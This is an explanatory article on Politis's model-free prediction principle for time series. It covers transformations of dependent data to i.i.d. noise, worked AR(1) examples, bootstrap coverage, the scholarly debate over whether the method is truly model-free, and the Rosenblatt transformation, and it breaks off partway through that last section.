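# Model-free prediction for time series

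## Background on forecasting dependent data

Model-free prediction is a statistical method for forecasting a time series, a sequence of measurements in time order, such as daily temperatures or stock returns. The forecaster finds an invertible transformation that turns the series into independent noise values with a common distribution, predicts the next noise value, and inverts the transformation to forecast the next measurement. Dimitris Politis, a statistician at the University of California, San Diego, proposed the method as a general principle in 2013, as an alternative to choosing a model equation and forecasting from it.

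### Independent data and dependent data

The values in an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) sample, such as repeated rolls of one die, all come from the same distribution and carry no information about one another. Forecasting the next value is easy because the past matters only for what it reveals about the common distribution. A forecaster with 1,000 past values can use their histogram as the forecast. Their average is a sensible single guess, and if the distribution is continuous, the range from the 50th smallest to the 50th largest has a 90% chance of containing the next value. Politis calls this prediction problem trivial, and the model-free method aims to reduce harder prediction problems to it.

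Most time series are not like this, since today's temperature says a good deal about tomorrow's. The simplest standard model of such dependence is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

$$Y_t = \varphi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varphi$ is a constant between −1 and 1 and the $\varepsilon_t$ are i.i.d. noise with mean zero. Take $\varphi = 0.9$ and normal noise with standard deviation 1. Over a long stretch the values spread around zero with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{1-0.81} \approx 2.29$, so a forecaster who treated them as i.i.d. would announce the same 90% range every day, about −3.8 to 3.8. Now suppose the latest value is 2. The next one will be 1.8 plus fresh noise, and the correct 90% range runs from about 0.16 to 3.44. The i.i.d. range is more than twice as wide and has the wrong centre.

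What the forecaster wants, then, is the predictive distribution, the distribution of the next value given everything observed so far:

$$F(y \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_n) = P(Y_{n+1} \le y \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_n).$$

If the data are i.i.d., conditioning on past observations does not change the distribution of the next one. For an AR(1) model with normal noise, the predictive distribution of $Y_{n+1}$ is normal, with mean $\varphi Y_n$ and variance equal to that of the noise.

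### Choosing one number

Often a user wants a single number, a point forecast. The best choice depends on how the user penalizes errors. Write $\mu$ for the mean of the predictive distribution and $c$ for the forecast. The expected squared error is

$$E[(Y-c)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mu - c)^2,$$

and only the second term depends on $c$, so the mean is optimal. For absolute error, consider raising $c$ by a tiny amount. The error grows by that amount whenever $Y$ lies below $c$ and shrinks by it whenever $Y$ lies above. Expected absolute error therefore changes at the rate $P(Y<c) - P(Y>c)$, which is zero when half the probability lies on each side. That point is the median.

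The predictive mean and median agree when the distribution is symmetric but can be far apart when it is skewed. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates a volatile asset value as the square of a normal variable with mean zero and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ that changes from day to day. The predictive mean is $\sigma_t^2$, but the predictive median is only $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$. Over 100,000 forecasts, a forecaster who knew the true variance and reported the mean had an average absolute error of 0.97. A "pessimist" who reported 0.05 every day did slightly better, at 0.96. Reporting the median reduced the error to 0.86. The informed forecaster lost to a constant only because she reported the mean, while the median is the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error. Using a point forecast that does not suit the error measure can distort any comparison of forecasting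 methods in the same way.

### Stationarity, correlation and memory

A forecaster usually has one history of one series and must estimate its distribution by pooling observations across time. This makes sense only if the distribution stays the same over time. A series is strictly stationary if its joint distributions do not change when time shifts. For example, the pair $(Y_1, Y_2)$ has the same distribution as $(Y_{101}, Y_{102})$, and the same holds for triples and longer stretches. The AR(1) above is strictly stationary once it has run long enough for the effect of its starting point to become negligible, but a series with a trend is not.

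Autocorrelation measures the linear part of the dependence. The autocovariance at lag $k$ is $\gamma(k) = \mathrm{Cov}(Y_t, Y_{t+k})$, and the autocorrelation is $\rho(k) = \gamma(k)/\gamma(0)$, a number between −1 and 1. Wang and Politis (2019), in *Model-free Bootstrap for a General Class of Stationary Time Series*, use the usual estimate of the first quantity,

$$\hat\gamma(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n-k}(Y_t - \bar Y)(Y_{t+k} - \bar Y),$$

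with $\bar Y$ the sample average. In the AR(1) with $\varphi = 0.9$ the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $0.9^k$, so it is 0.9 after one day and still 0.35 after ten.

Zero autocorrelation does not imply independence, and this causes much of the difficulty in forecasting dependent data. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be i.i.d. standard normal and set $Y_t = \varepsilon_t \varepsilon_{t-1}$. The autocorrelations of this series are zero at all nonzero lags. Yet neighbouring values share a factor, so a large value (of either sign) tends to follow a large value, and the squares $Y_t^2$ and $Y_{t+1}^2$ have correlation 1/4. Statisticians call a series white noise if it is uncorrelated, even if it is not independent. Removing all the correlation from a data set and treating the result as i.i.d. could therefore discard information about how variable the next value will be. If the values are jointly normal, however,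 uncorrelated does imply independent.

A different way to describe dependence is by the length of the memory. A Markov series of order $p$ is one whose next value depends on the past only through the last $p$ values, so that

$$P(Y_t \le y \mid Y_{t-1}, Y_{t-2}, \dots) = P(Y_t \le y \mid Y_{t-1},\dots,Y_{t-p}).$$

The AR(1) model is Markov of order 1. But the Markov definition does not restrict the form of the dependence, so an order-1 series can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

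### Prediction intervals and coverage

A 90% prediction interval is a range, computed from the data so far, that should contain the next value with probability 90%. Its coverage is the actual probability that it does. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes this from a confidence interval, which concerns a fixed but unknown quantity such as the long-run mean. With enough data, a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards a point, but the AR(1) interval above cannot be narrower than about 3.3 without losing coverage, because the next noise value is still unknown.

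If the predictive distribution were known, its 5% and 95% quantiles would give a 90% interval at once. In practice the forecaster estimates them, and the usual standard is a large-sample one. Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025), in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, state it as follows: an interval $[l_n, u_n]$ is asymptotically valid at level $1-\beta$ if

$$P(l_n \le Y_{n+1} \le u_n \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_n) \to 1-\beta \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

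This guarantee does not apply to a series of 100 values, where coverage can fall well short of the target. The probability is also conditional on the observed history, which is a stronger requirement than 90% coverage on average over all possible histories.

The definition also assumes continuous data. Faymonville and colleagues give the example of a six-level air-quality index whose predictive probabilities, for levels 0 to 5, are 0.58, 0.20, 0.11, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01. The set {0, 1, 2} has 89% coverage, and adding level 3 raises it to 98%. No set of levels has exactly 95% coverage.

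### The probability integral transform and the bootstrap

Model-free prediction requires moving values from one distribution to another, and the standard tool for this is the probability integral transform. If $Y$ has a continuous distribution function $F$, then $U = F(Y)$ is uniform on 0 to 1. When $F$ is strictly increasing, this follows from $P(F(Y) \le u) = P(Y \le F^{-1}(u)) = u$.

Suppose waiting times at a counter follow an exponential distribution with mean 10 minutes, so that $F(y) = 1 - e^{-y/10}$. For a wait of 5 minutes, $F(5) = 0.393$, so 39.3% of waits are shorter. The inverse, $F^{-1}(u) = -10\ln(1-u)$, converts 0.393 back to 5 minutes. Applying the inverse of the standard normal distribution function to 0.393 instead gives −0.27. Transforming every wait this way produces values with a standard normal distribution, but it does not make them independent. If long waits tend to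 follow one another, so will high transformed values.

Point forecasts need some care when they are transformed back to the original scale. Chatfield discusses forecasting the logarithm of a variable. Exponentiating the two ends of a 90% interval for $\log Y$ gives a 90% interval for $Y$, but exponentiating the mean of $\log Y$ does not give the mean of $Y$. If $\log Y$ is standard normal, exponentiating its mean gives 1, which is the median of $Y$, while the mean of $Y$ is $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$. Chatfield remarks that forecasters rarely correct for this difference.

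The ordinary bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates how much a statistic such as the average would vary from one sample to another. The analyst draws $n$ values with replacement from the $n$ observed ones, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times to see the spread. Random drawing destroys the time order, so the procedure is wrong for a dependent series. Gilda (2026), in *tsbootstrap*, tested nominal 90% bootstrap confidence intervals for the mean on series of 200 values. The intervals covered the mean 89.6% of the time when the values were independent, but only 27.8% of the time when they came from an AR(1) with $\varphi = 0.9$. Dependence of this strength multiplies the variance of the average by roughly $(1+\varphi)/(1-\varphi) = 19$. The bootstrap misses this increase, so its intervals are about 4.4 times too narrow and should cover the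 mean roughly 29% of the time.

Resampling blocks of consecutive values raised coverage to about 70% in Gilda's study. Fitting an autoregression and resampling its estimated noise gave the best coverage, 83.1%, but this was only partly a fair test of the method because the data came from an autoregression. Model-free prediction adopts the idea of resampling noise instead of observations.

### Forecasting from a fitted model

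The usual route to a forecast has three steps: choose a model, fit it, and forecast as if it were true. With an AR(1) for a series with mean zero, the forecaster estimates $\varphi$ by least squares,

$$\hat\varphi = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^n Y_t Y_{t-1}}{\sum_{t=2}^n Y_{t-1}^2},$$

and computes the residuals $\hat\varepsilon_t = Y_t - \hat\varphi Y_{t-1}$, whose standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ estimates that of the noise. The point forecast is $\hat\varphi Y_n$ and the 90% interval is $\hat\varphi Y_n \pm 1.645\,\hat\sigma$. If the noise does not look normal, quantiles of the residuals can replace the $\pm 1.645\,\hat\sigma$. Richer models follow the same steps, including the GARCH models of financial returns, in which the variance changes over time.

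This works very well when the model is right. The error from estimating $\varphi$ shrinks as the series grows, and Chatfield considers it minor for samples above about 50. Statisticians have worked out prediction intervals for many models, but each interval is valid only under its model's assumptions, as Dai, Wu and Politis (2026) point out in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*.

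One of Gilda's test series makes a good illustration. It follows

$$Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + \sigma_t \varepsilon_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 0.2 + 0.4\,Y_{t-1}^2,$$

so the noise is louder after a large value; take $\varepsilon_t$ to be standard normal. A forecaster who fits an ordinary AR(1) to a long stretch will get the coefficient 0.5 right. The residuals will have an average variance of about 0.43, and the 90% interval will be the point forecast plus or minus 1.08, every day. On average over all days its coverage is close to 90%, so a routine check would raise no alarm. But after a value near zero the interval covers the next value 98% of the time, and after a value of 1.5, about two standard deviations out, it covers only 70%. The interval is least reliable exactly when the series is most volatile.

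When no member of a model family is true, more data makes the parameter estimate more precise but does not correct the model. Faymonville and colleagues explain that the estimate settles on the member that fits best, and that which member fits best depends on the method of estimation.

Forecasters also usually don't know beforehand which model to fit. They try many, pick the one that fits best, and then compute prediction intervals as if they had known the model all along. Chatfield calls this illogical and gives it as one reason prediction intervals tend to be too narrow in practice. He cites David Draper's analysis of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990. The forecasts differed widely, and none of the intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance to uncertainty about the future given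 the chosen model, which is normally the only part an analyst reports. The intervals probably failed partly because the oil market changed after 1980, which no method that learns only from past data could be expected to predict.

One response is to assume less. Politis describes this progression for regression, where the model is $Y = \mu(X) + \varepsilon$ and $X$ could be the previous value of the series. A parametric model specifies both the function $\mu$ and the noise distribution up to a few unknown numbers. A semiparametric model leaves the noise distribution unspecified, and a nonparametric model leaves $\mu$ unspecified as well. Even the nonparametric model assumes that the noise is added to $\mu(X)$ and has the same distribution whatever came before. That assumption fails for the series with the louder noise, whatever $\mu$ is. Letting the size of the noise vary with $X$ would fix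 that case, but not a series whose next value has a skewed distribution after a rise and a symmetric one after a fall.

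## The model-free prediction principle

Politis's response is to look for a transformation of the data instead of writing down an equation for the series. He began with financial returns. *Publications of Dimitris N. Politis* lists a 2003 discussion paper on model-free volatility prediction and the 2007 journal article that grew out of it. In *Model-free model-fitting and predictive distributions* (2013), published with discussion in *TEST*, Politis stated the idea as a general principle and worked it out for regression. His 2015 book, *Model-Free Prediction and Regression*, also covers time series.

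### The principle in four parts

Suppose a forecaster has observed $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ and wants to forecast $h(Y_{n+1})$, where $h$ is any function of the next value. The simplest choice is $h(y)=y$. In finance $h(y)=y^2$ is common, because squared returns measure volatility. If $h$ equals 1 when the temperature is below freezing and 0 otherwise, then the mean of $h(Y_{n+1})$ is the probability of frost. The 2013 principle has four parts:

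- (a) For each series length $m$, find a transformation $H_m$ that turns $(Y_1,\dots,Y_m)$ into $m$ i.i.d. noise values $(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_m)$ with some distribution $F_m$.
- (b) Choose $H_m$ to be invertible, so that the last data value is a function of the earlier data and the last noise value: $Y_m = g_m(Y_1,\dots,Y_{m-1},\varepsilon_m)$.
- (c) To minimize expected squared error, forecast $h(Y_{n+1})$ by the mean of $h(g_{n+1}(Y_1,\dots,Y_n,\varepsilon))$, holding the data fixed and letting $\varepsilon$ vary according to $F_{n+1}$.
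- (d) Take the whole distribution of that quantity as the predictive distribution of $h(Y_{n+1})$. Its median minimizes expected absolute error.

If other variables help to predict the series, $H_m$ and $g_m$ can depend on them too.

### From the transformation to the predictive equation

With $m=n+1$, the equation in part (b) is the predictive equation. Politis derives it by inverting the transformation for the series that includes the unknown next value:

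$$(Y_1,\dots,Y_{n+1}) = H_{n+1}^{-1}(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{n+1}).$$

The last coordinate on the left is $Y_{n+1}$, so the next value is a function of all $n+1$ noise values. The forecaster already has the first $n$ of them, because applying $H_n$ to the observed data produces them. Only $\varepsilon_{n+1}$ is missing, which gives

$$Y_{n+1} = g_{n+1}(Y_1,\dots,Y_n,\varepsilon_{n+1}).$$

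The argument works only if each noise value depends only on present and past data, so that the first $n$ noise values stay the same when the series grows by one. Not every transformation to i.i.d. noise has this property. Take two normal values $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. One way to remove the correlation is to multiply the pair by the symmetric inverse square root of its covariance matrix. The results, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, are independent standard normal values, as part (a) requires, but each of them mixes $Y_1$ with $Y_2$. Solving for $Y_2$ gives $Y_2 = 0.63\,Y_1 + 0.51\,\varepsilon_2$. A forecaster who replaced $\varepsilon_2$ with a fresh standard normal draw would centre the forecast on $0.63\,Y_1$ instead of the correct $0.9\,Y_1$, because $\varepsilon_2$ has correlation 0.53 with $Y_1$ and the fresh draw has none. A transformation that works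 forward in time avoids this problem by leaving $Y_1$ unchanged and setting $\varepsilon_2 = (Y_2 - 0.9\,Y_1)/\sqrt{0.19}$.

When $\varepsilon_{n+1}$ is independent of the past, parts (c) and (d) follow directly. Conditioning on the data fixes $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ and leaves the distribution of $\varepsilon_{n+1}$ unchanged, so

$$P\big(h(Y_{n+1}) \le y \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_n\big) = P\big(h(g_{n+1}(Y_1,\dots,Y_n,\varepsilon)) \le y\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim F_{n+1}.$$

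The right-hand side describes i.i.d. data, for which forecasting is easy. If the forecaster does not know the noise distribution, the recovered values $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ can stand in for it. Each one, put into the predictive equation in turn, gives a candidate for the next value:

$$h\big(g_{n+1}(Y_1,\dots,Y_n,\varepsilon_i)\big), \qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

The average of the $n$ candidates estimates the predictive mean, their median estimates the predictive median, and their histogram estimates the predictive distribution. The forecaster applies $h$ before averaging, which avoids the error Chatfield described for logarithms.

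### A Gaussian autoregression worked through

For some series a suitable transformation is already at hand. *A New Model-free Prediction Method* (2021) gives linear time series as the natural case, and the AR(1) with $\varphi = 0.9$ and standard normal noise is the simplest of these. Its transformation is

$$\varepsilon_1 = \sqrt{1-0.81}\;Y_1, \qquad \varepsilon_t = Y_t - 0.9\,Y_{t-1} \quad (t \ge 2).$$

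The first line scales $Y_1$ from standard deviation 2.29 to 1. All the $\varepsilon_t$ are then independent and standard normal, which is part (a). If the noise were not normal, $\varepsilon_1$ would have the same variance as the other $\varepsilon_t$ but generally a different distribution, and the forecaster could drop $\varepsilon_1$. The inverse rebuilds the series, starting with $Y_1 = \varepsilon_1/\sqrt{0.19}$, then $Y_2 = 0.9\,Y_1 + \varepsilon_2$, and so on. Its last line is the predictive equation of part (b), $Y_{n+1} = 0.9\,Y_n + \varepsilon_{n+1}$.

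If the latest value is again 2, then $Y_{n+1} = 1.8 + \varepsilon_{n+1}$, with mean and median 1.8. This equation and the noise distribution also determine predictions for functions of the next value and the probabilities of events. The square of the next value has predictive mean $1.8^2 + 1 = 4.24$ and median 3.24, while $e^{Y_{n+1}}$ has mean $e^{2.3} \approx 9.97$ and median $e^{1.8} \approx 6.05$. The probability that the next value is negative is 3.6%.

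A forecaster who knows the transformation but not the noise distribution would use the recovered noise. Here is the calculation for a series of four values, far too few for a real forecast:

| $t$ | $Y_t$ | Recovered noise $\varepsilon_t$ | Candidate $1.8+\varepsilon_t$ | Candidate squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 2.24 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.55 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
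| 4 | 2.0 | 1.28 | 3.08 | 9.49 |

The candidates have mean 2.24 and median 2.32, and their squares have mean 5.45 and median 5.38. These are all above the exact answers because the four noise values happen to average 0.44 instead of zero. With several hundred values the gap would usually be small.

### Several steps ahead

To forecast further ahead, the forecaster applies the predictive equation repeatedly, with a new noise value at each step. Wu, Karmakar and Gupta (2023), in *GARCHX-NoVaS*, write the result as a function of the observed data and $k$ future noise values:

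$$Y_{n+k} = f_{n+k}(Y_1,\dots,Y_n,\varepsilon_{n+1},\dots,\varepsilon_{n+k}).$$

Applying the AR(1) recursion twice gives $Y_{n+2} = 0.81\,Y_n + 0.9\,\varepsilon_{n+1} + \varepsilon_{n+2}$. If $Y_n = 2$, the two-step forecast has mean 1.62 and variance $0.81 + 1 = 1.81$. After five steps the mean is 1.18 and the variance is 3.43. As the horizon grows, the forecast approaches the long-run distribution, which has mean zero and variance 5.26, and the effect of the latest observation fades.

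In a linear series, the forecaster gets the right mean by feeding the one-step forecast back into the equation as if it were an observation. This shortcut can fail badly in a nonlinear series. Suppose the latest value is 1.5 in Gilda's series with the louder noise, $Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + \sigma_t\varepsilon_t$ with $\sigma_t^2 = 0.2 + 0.4\,Y_{t-1}^2$. The one-step forecast is 0.75. Treating 0.75 as the next value gives a variance of $0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.5625 = 0.425$ for the value after it. But the next value will probably not be 0.75, and if it is far from zero, the noise that follows has a high variance. Allowing for the uncertainty in the next value, the two-step variance is 1.14, well over twice as large.

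Wu and colleagues therefore use simulation. They draw a set of future noise values, run the equation forward, and record the outcome. They repeat this 2,000 times in their data analysis. They draw the noise from its distribution if they know it, and otherwise resample the recovered noise. The average and median of the outcomes are the point forecasts. Because each run produces a complete future path, the simulation can also forecast a property of the whole path, such as average volatility over the next 30 days.

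### Making the data normal first

It can be hard to transform a dependent series into i.i.d. noise in one step, and it is also hard to confirm that the transformation worked. Independence requires the joint probabilities of all pairs, triples and longer combinations to factor into products, and a finite data set is not enough to check them all.

*The Model-Free Prediction Principle*, a chapter of Politis's 2015 book, allows the forecaster to transform the data into something "i.i.d. or Gaussian", since a linear step called whitening can then make Gaussian data i.i.d. Suppose the transformed data form a vector $Z = (Z_1,\dots,Z_m)$ that is jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma = CC^\top$, where $C$ has zeros above its diagonal, then the entries of $\varepsilon = C^{-1}Z$ have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. They are also independent, because linear combinations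 of jointly normal values are jointly normal, and uncorrelated jointly normal values are independent. The zeros in $C$ make each $\varepsilon_t$ depend only on $Z_1,\dots,Z_t$, as the predictive equation requires.

If the variables are jointly normal, checking for independence requires only their pairwise correlations. If the series is also stationary, one autocorrelation per lag is enough, and any statistics package can plot these.

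Das and Politis follow this route in *Predictive inference for locally stationary time series* (2017). Let $D_t$ be the distribution function of the series at time $t$, and $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function. They set $Z_t = \Phi^{-1}(D_t(Y_t))$, whiten, and obtain the predictive equation

$$Y_{n+1} = D_{n+1}^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(c_1\varepsilon_1 + \dots + c_n\varepsilon_n + c_{n+1}\varepsilon_{n+1}\big)\Big),$$

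where $c_1,\dots,c_{n+1}$ is the last row of $C$. The sum in the middle is the next normal value $Z_{n+1}$. Applying $\Phi$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and $D_{n+1}^{-1}$ converts that number to the original scale.

Suppose again that waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 10 minutes, and that their normal versions follow an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5. If the last wait was 20 minutes, then $Z_n = 1.10$ and the next normal value is $0.55 + 0.87\,\varepsilon_{n+1}$. Transforming its median back gives a median wait of 12.3 minutes, compared with 6.9 minutes without knowing the last wait. The 90% range runs from about 2 to 37 minutes. The equation is linear on the normal scale but not in minutes, and the range is highly asymmetric.

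The normal route depends on joint normality, which making each value normal on its own does not guarantee. Take the product series $Y_t = \varepsilon_t\varepsilon_{t-1}$. We can always convert each $Y_t$ separately to a standard normal value. The converted values are uncorrelated at every lag because the sign of each $\varepsilon_t$ is random, so whitening leaves them unchanged. Large values still follow large values, as in the original series, but the autocorrelations do not show this dependence. Forecasts that treat the converted values as independent would miss every change in volatility. Plotting the autocorrelations of the squares would reveal the problem in this case. That is a sensible extra check for anyone using the normal route, though it does not prove joint normality.

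### Is a transformation a model under another name?

A sceptic can object that the principle produces what ordinary modelling starts with, an equation that gives the next value as a function of the past and a new noise value. Wu and colleagues write the general time series model in this form, and Das and Politis remark that their predictive equation works "like a model equation". Choosing a transformation would then amount to choosing a model.

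Politis has several answers, some better than others. One is that the predictive equation may change with the sample size, while a model equation stays the same. *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) describes the transformation as "sample size adaptive". This does not separate the two approaches, because a fixed model can also have a predictive equation that changes with the sample size. Let $Y_t = e_t + e_{t-1}$, with $e_t$ i.i.d. standard normal. After one observation, the best forecast of $Y_2$ is $\tfrac12 Y_1$, with error variance 3/2. After two, the best forecast of $Y_3$ is $\tfrac23 Y_2 - \tfrac13 Y_1$, with error variance 4/3. The weights change with every new observation, although the same equation generates the whole series.

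His claim that the forecaster assumes no form for the equation in advance matters more. Wang and Politis call this the power of the approach. In Politis's model-free version of regression, the pairs $(X_j, Y_j)$ share one conditional distribution, $D_x(y) = P(Y_j \le y \mid X_j = x)$, and nothing restricts how its shape varies with $x$. Replacing $Y_j$ by $D_{X_j}(Y_j)$ gives uniform noise whatever that shape is. If $X$ is the previous value of a series, this covers the example that the additive models could not handle, where the next value is skewed after a rise and symmetric after a fall, even if the forecaster did not anticipate that pattern.

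Politis also aims for i.i.d. noise, whereas a modeller tries to recover the true parameters. Wang and Politis stress that fitting a model and predicting have "very different objective functions". The difference matters in practice for Gilda's series with the louder noise. The ordinary AR(1) fit estimates the parameters well there, but its residuals are not i.i.d. A forecaster who wants i.i.d. noise would need a further step, dividing each residual by $\sqrt{0.2 + 0.4\,Y_{t-1}^2}$. Another advantage of aiming for i.i.d. noise is that the forecaster can compute the transformed values and test them, but cannot observe the true parameters. Politis connects this preference for observable quantities with the statistical philosophy of Bruno de Finetti.

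#### When an additive model holds

If the additive model $Y = \mu(X) + \varepsilon$ is true, subtracting $\mu(X)$ from each value of $Y$ leaves i.i.d. noise, so the transformation outputs the residuals, as Politis notes. His method then becomes the familiar resampling of residuals, and the predictive equation is the model equation. A sceptic can rightly say that only the name has changed in this case, but Politis can reply that his principle includes successful modelling as a special case.

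It matters more whether the forecaster knows that the model holds. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 values of the AR(1) with $\varphi = 0.9$, and the latest is 2. Using the model, the forecaster can pool all 999 residuals to estimate the distribution of the next value. Estimating $D_x$ without a model means relying mainly on past occasions when the series was near 2, and only about 60 of the 1,000 values will be within 0.25 of 2. With a sixteenth of the data, the estimated quantiles will have roughly four times the standard error. Ignoring the model's equation therefore makes the estimates much less precise if the equation is correct, but protects the forecaster if it is wrong.

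#### When the transformation borrows its form from a model

Many applications to financial returns start from an existing model. NoVaS, the transformation that divides each return by a local measure of its size, is based on the ARCH model, in which today's variance depends on recent squared returns. Wu and colleagues extend it by starting from GARCHX, a GARCH model with outside variables added. They argue that the method is still "model-free" because a model inspired the transformation but does not constrain the prediction step. They also argue that the analyst does not have to choose among many GARCH models, which makes the method more robust when the model is wrong.

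The plain ARCH form shows how far that defence goes. It gives the transformation and the predictive equation

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{Y_t}{\sqrt{a + b\,Y_{t-1}^2}}, \qquad Y_{n+1} = \varepsilon_{n+1}\sqrt{a + b\,Y_n^2}.$$

A forecaster can choose $a$ and $b$ to make the $\varepsilon_t$ look as i.i.d. as possible without believing that the market follows an ARCH model. But for any $a$ and $b$, a fall of 3% and a rise of 3% lead to the same predictive distribution, so no choice will produce i.i.d. noise in a market that becomes more volatile after falls than after rises of equal size. This restriction comes from the ARCH form and remains even when the form is used only as a transformation. The forecaster must also still choose whether to start from ARCH, GARCH or GARCHX. Wu and colleagues say that the approach works "as long as a suitable transformation function can be found", and this is a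 substantial condition when the form is borrowed from an existing model.

Davies makes a related point in a *Rejoinder* in *Statistica* about a different regression method. He observes that anyone can calculate an average without assuming that the data are normal, and that the problems start with confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. Similarly, a forecaster can divide returns by a formula taken from ARCH without assuming anything about the data, but the claim that the resulting interval has 90% coverage depends on the $\varepsilon_t$ being close to i.i.d.

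### The discussion in *TEST*

The journal printed the 2013 paper with five comments, by Juan Cuesta-Albertos, Manuel Febrero-Bande, Stefan Sperlich, Ingrid Van Keilegom and Carlos Velasco, and a rejoinder by Politis. Sperlich's *Comments on: Model-free model-fitting and predictive distributions* (2013) calls the principle a universal tool and predicts that it will open a new field of research, but warns readers not to take the label "model-free" too literally. Politis had applied the principle both within an additive model and without one, and named the second approach "model-free model-fitting". Sperlich pointed out that in both cases the analyst's choices still affect the size and location of the prediction interval. He noted that even a nonparametric method involves such choices, including the bandwidth, which determines how close a past observation must be to count as similar. In the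 models with group effects that Sperlich studies, a bad bandwidth in the bootstrap can make coverage too low or too high.

He also raised the matter of dependence. A model often gives the analyst a way to handle responses that depend on one another, and without a model this is harder. Politis had treated time series in earlier papers, Sperlich noted, but only in the version that starts from a model. His example was data in clusters, such as households within districts, where the standard model adds a random effect $u_d$ for each district $d$:

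$$Y_{d,t} = \mu(x_{d,t}) + u_d + \sigma(x_{d,t})\,\varepsilon_{d,t}.$$

Extending the model-based version of the principle to this case was nearly straightforward, because the bootstrap needs only one more step, to draw new district effects as well as new noise. He thought the model-free version would be much harder to extend, and expected that anyone who tried to build in the district effects would be tempted to go back to a model. He therefore asked whether the fully model-free method is desirable at all when the analyst already knows something about the structure of the data, and how to choose between the two methods. As a partial answer, the AR(1) calculation above shows that reliable knowledge of the structure can substitute for a great deal of data, but the forecaster still has to judge how reliable that knowledge is, which is the old problem of model selection.

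Sperlich expected the method to work well for averages of many predictions too, but he was less sure that it would still outperform other methods. Official statisticians, for example, may need to predict thousands of missing responses but report only the mean for each district. Averaging makes the task easier for every method, so a weaker method might do nearly as well.

Van Keilegom (2013), in a comment of the same title, praised the paper as a fresh view of prediction intervals and proposed two research topics. One was endogeneity, where a predictor is correlated with the unobserved influences on the response. The other was the theory of the intervals, which in 2013 were supported largely by simulations. Later work has supplied some of that theory. For example, Wang and Politis proved in 2019 that the estimated transformation and its inverse are consistent for a class of weakly dependent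 stationary series, and that the bootstrap built on them is valid.

### No model equation, but still assumptions

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "model". In everyday statistical work, a model is an equation, such as the AR(1), and a method that does not specify one is model-free. Mathematical statisticians also use the word for any set of distributions that the data might have come from. In that sense, Politis's model-free regression also has a model, a very large one that contains every smooth $D_x$. Politis intends the first meaning, which does not imply that the method works under all conditions.

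In defining the task, he adds the qualification that the forecaster finds the transformation by "using the structure of the problem". In regression, the structure is that the conditional distribution $D_x$ is the same for every observation. In a time series, it might be that the same rule links each value to the previous one throughout the history and into tomorrow. Dai and colleagues describe the 2013 principle as based on the probability integral transform, and they restrict their own work to Markov series because this simplifies the transformation. The Markov assumption is weaker than assuming an autoregression with normal noise, but a series with long memory would violate it.

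The method also requires smoothness. If the latest value of a continuous series is exactly 2, the history almost certainly contains no other value of exactly 2. The forecaster can then use past data to predict what follows only if the series behaves in much the same way after a 1.9 or a 2.1 as after a 2.

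## Whether a transformation to independent noise exists

Politis's principle is to find a transformation of the data to i.i.d. noise, so it is useful only if such a transformation exists. One always exists for a finite stretch of continuous data, however complicated the dependence. Murray Rosenblatt constructed one in his 1952 paper *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* by applying the probability integral transform to one value after another. He intended it for goodness-of-fit tests rather than forecasting.

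### The Rosenblatt transformation

Write $F_t(y \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1})$ for the distribution function of $Y_t$ given the earlier values, and assume that it is continuous in $y$. The Rosenblatt transformation is

$$U_1 = F_1(Y_1), \quad U_2 = F_2(Y_2 \mid Y_1), \quad \dots, \quad U_n = F_n(Y_n \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{n-1}).$$

Each $U_t$ gives the position of $Y_t$ within its predictive distribution given the past. If $U_t = 0.95$, then $Y_t$ is at the 95th percentile of that distribution.

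To see that the outputs are i.i.d. uniform, hold the past fixed. Given $Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1}$, the next value has distribution function $F_t$, so the probability integral transform gives

$$P(U_t \le u \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1}) = u, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every past. So $U_t$ is uniform and independent of $Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1}$, and therefore also of $U_1,\dots,U_{t-1}$, which are functions of those values. Applying this at $t = 2, 3, \dots, n$ in turn splits the joint probability into a product,

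$$P(U_1 \le u_1, \dots, U_n \le u_n) = u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n,$$

and this is the joint distribution of $n$ independent uniform values. Pournaderi (2026), in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests*, gives the argument in this form; Rosenblatt did the same thing with a change of variables in an integral. The proof does not require stationarity, a Markov property or fading memory, so a series with a trend qualifies as well.

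Normal noise is preferable for many methods, and we can obtain it by setting $Z_t = \Phi^{-1}(U_t)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The $Z_t$ are standard normal, and they stay independent because each $U_t$ is transformed separately.

The inverse rebuilds the data in time order:

$$Y_1 = F_1^{-1}(\Phi(Z_1)), \qquad Y_2 = F_2^{-1}(\Phi(Z_2) \mid Y_1), \qquad \dots$$

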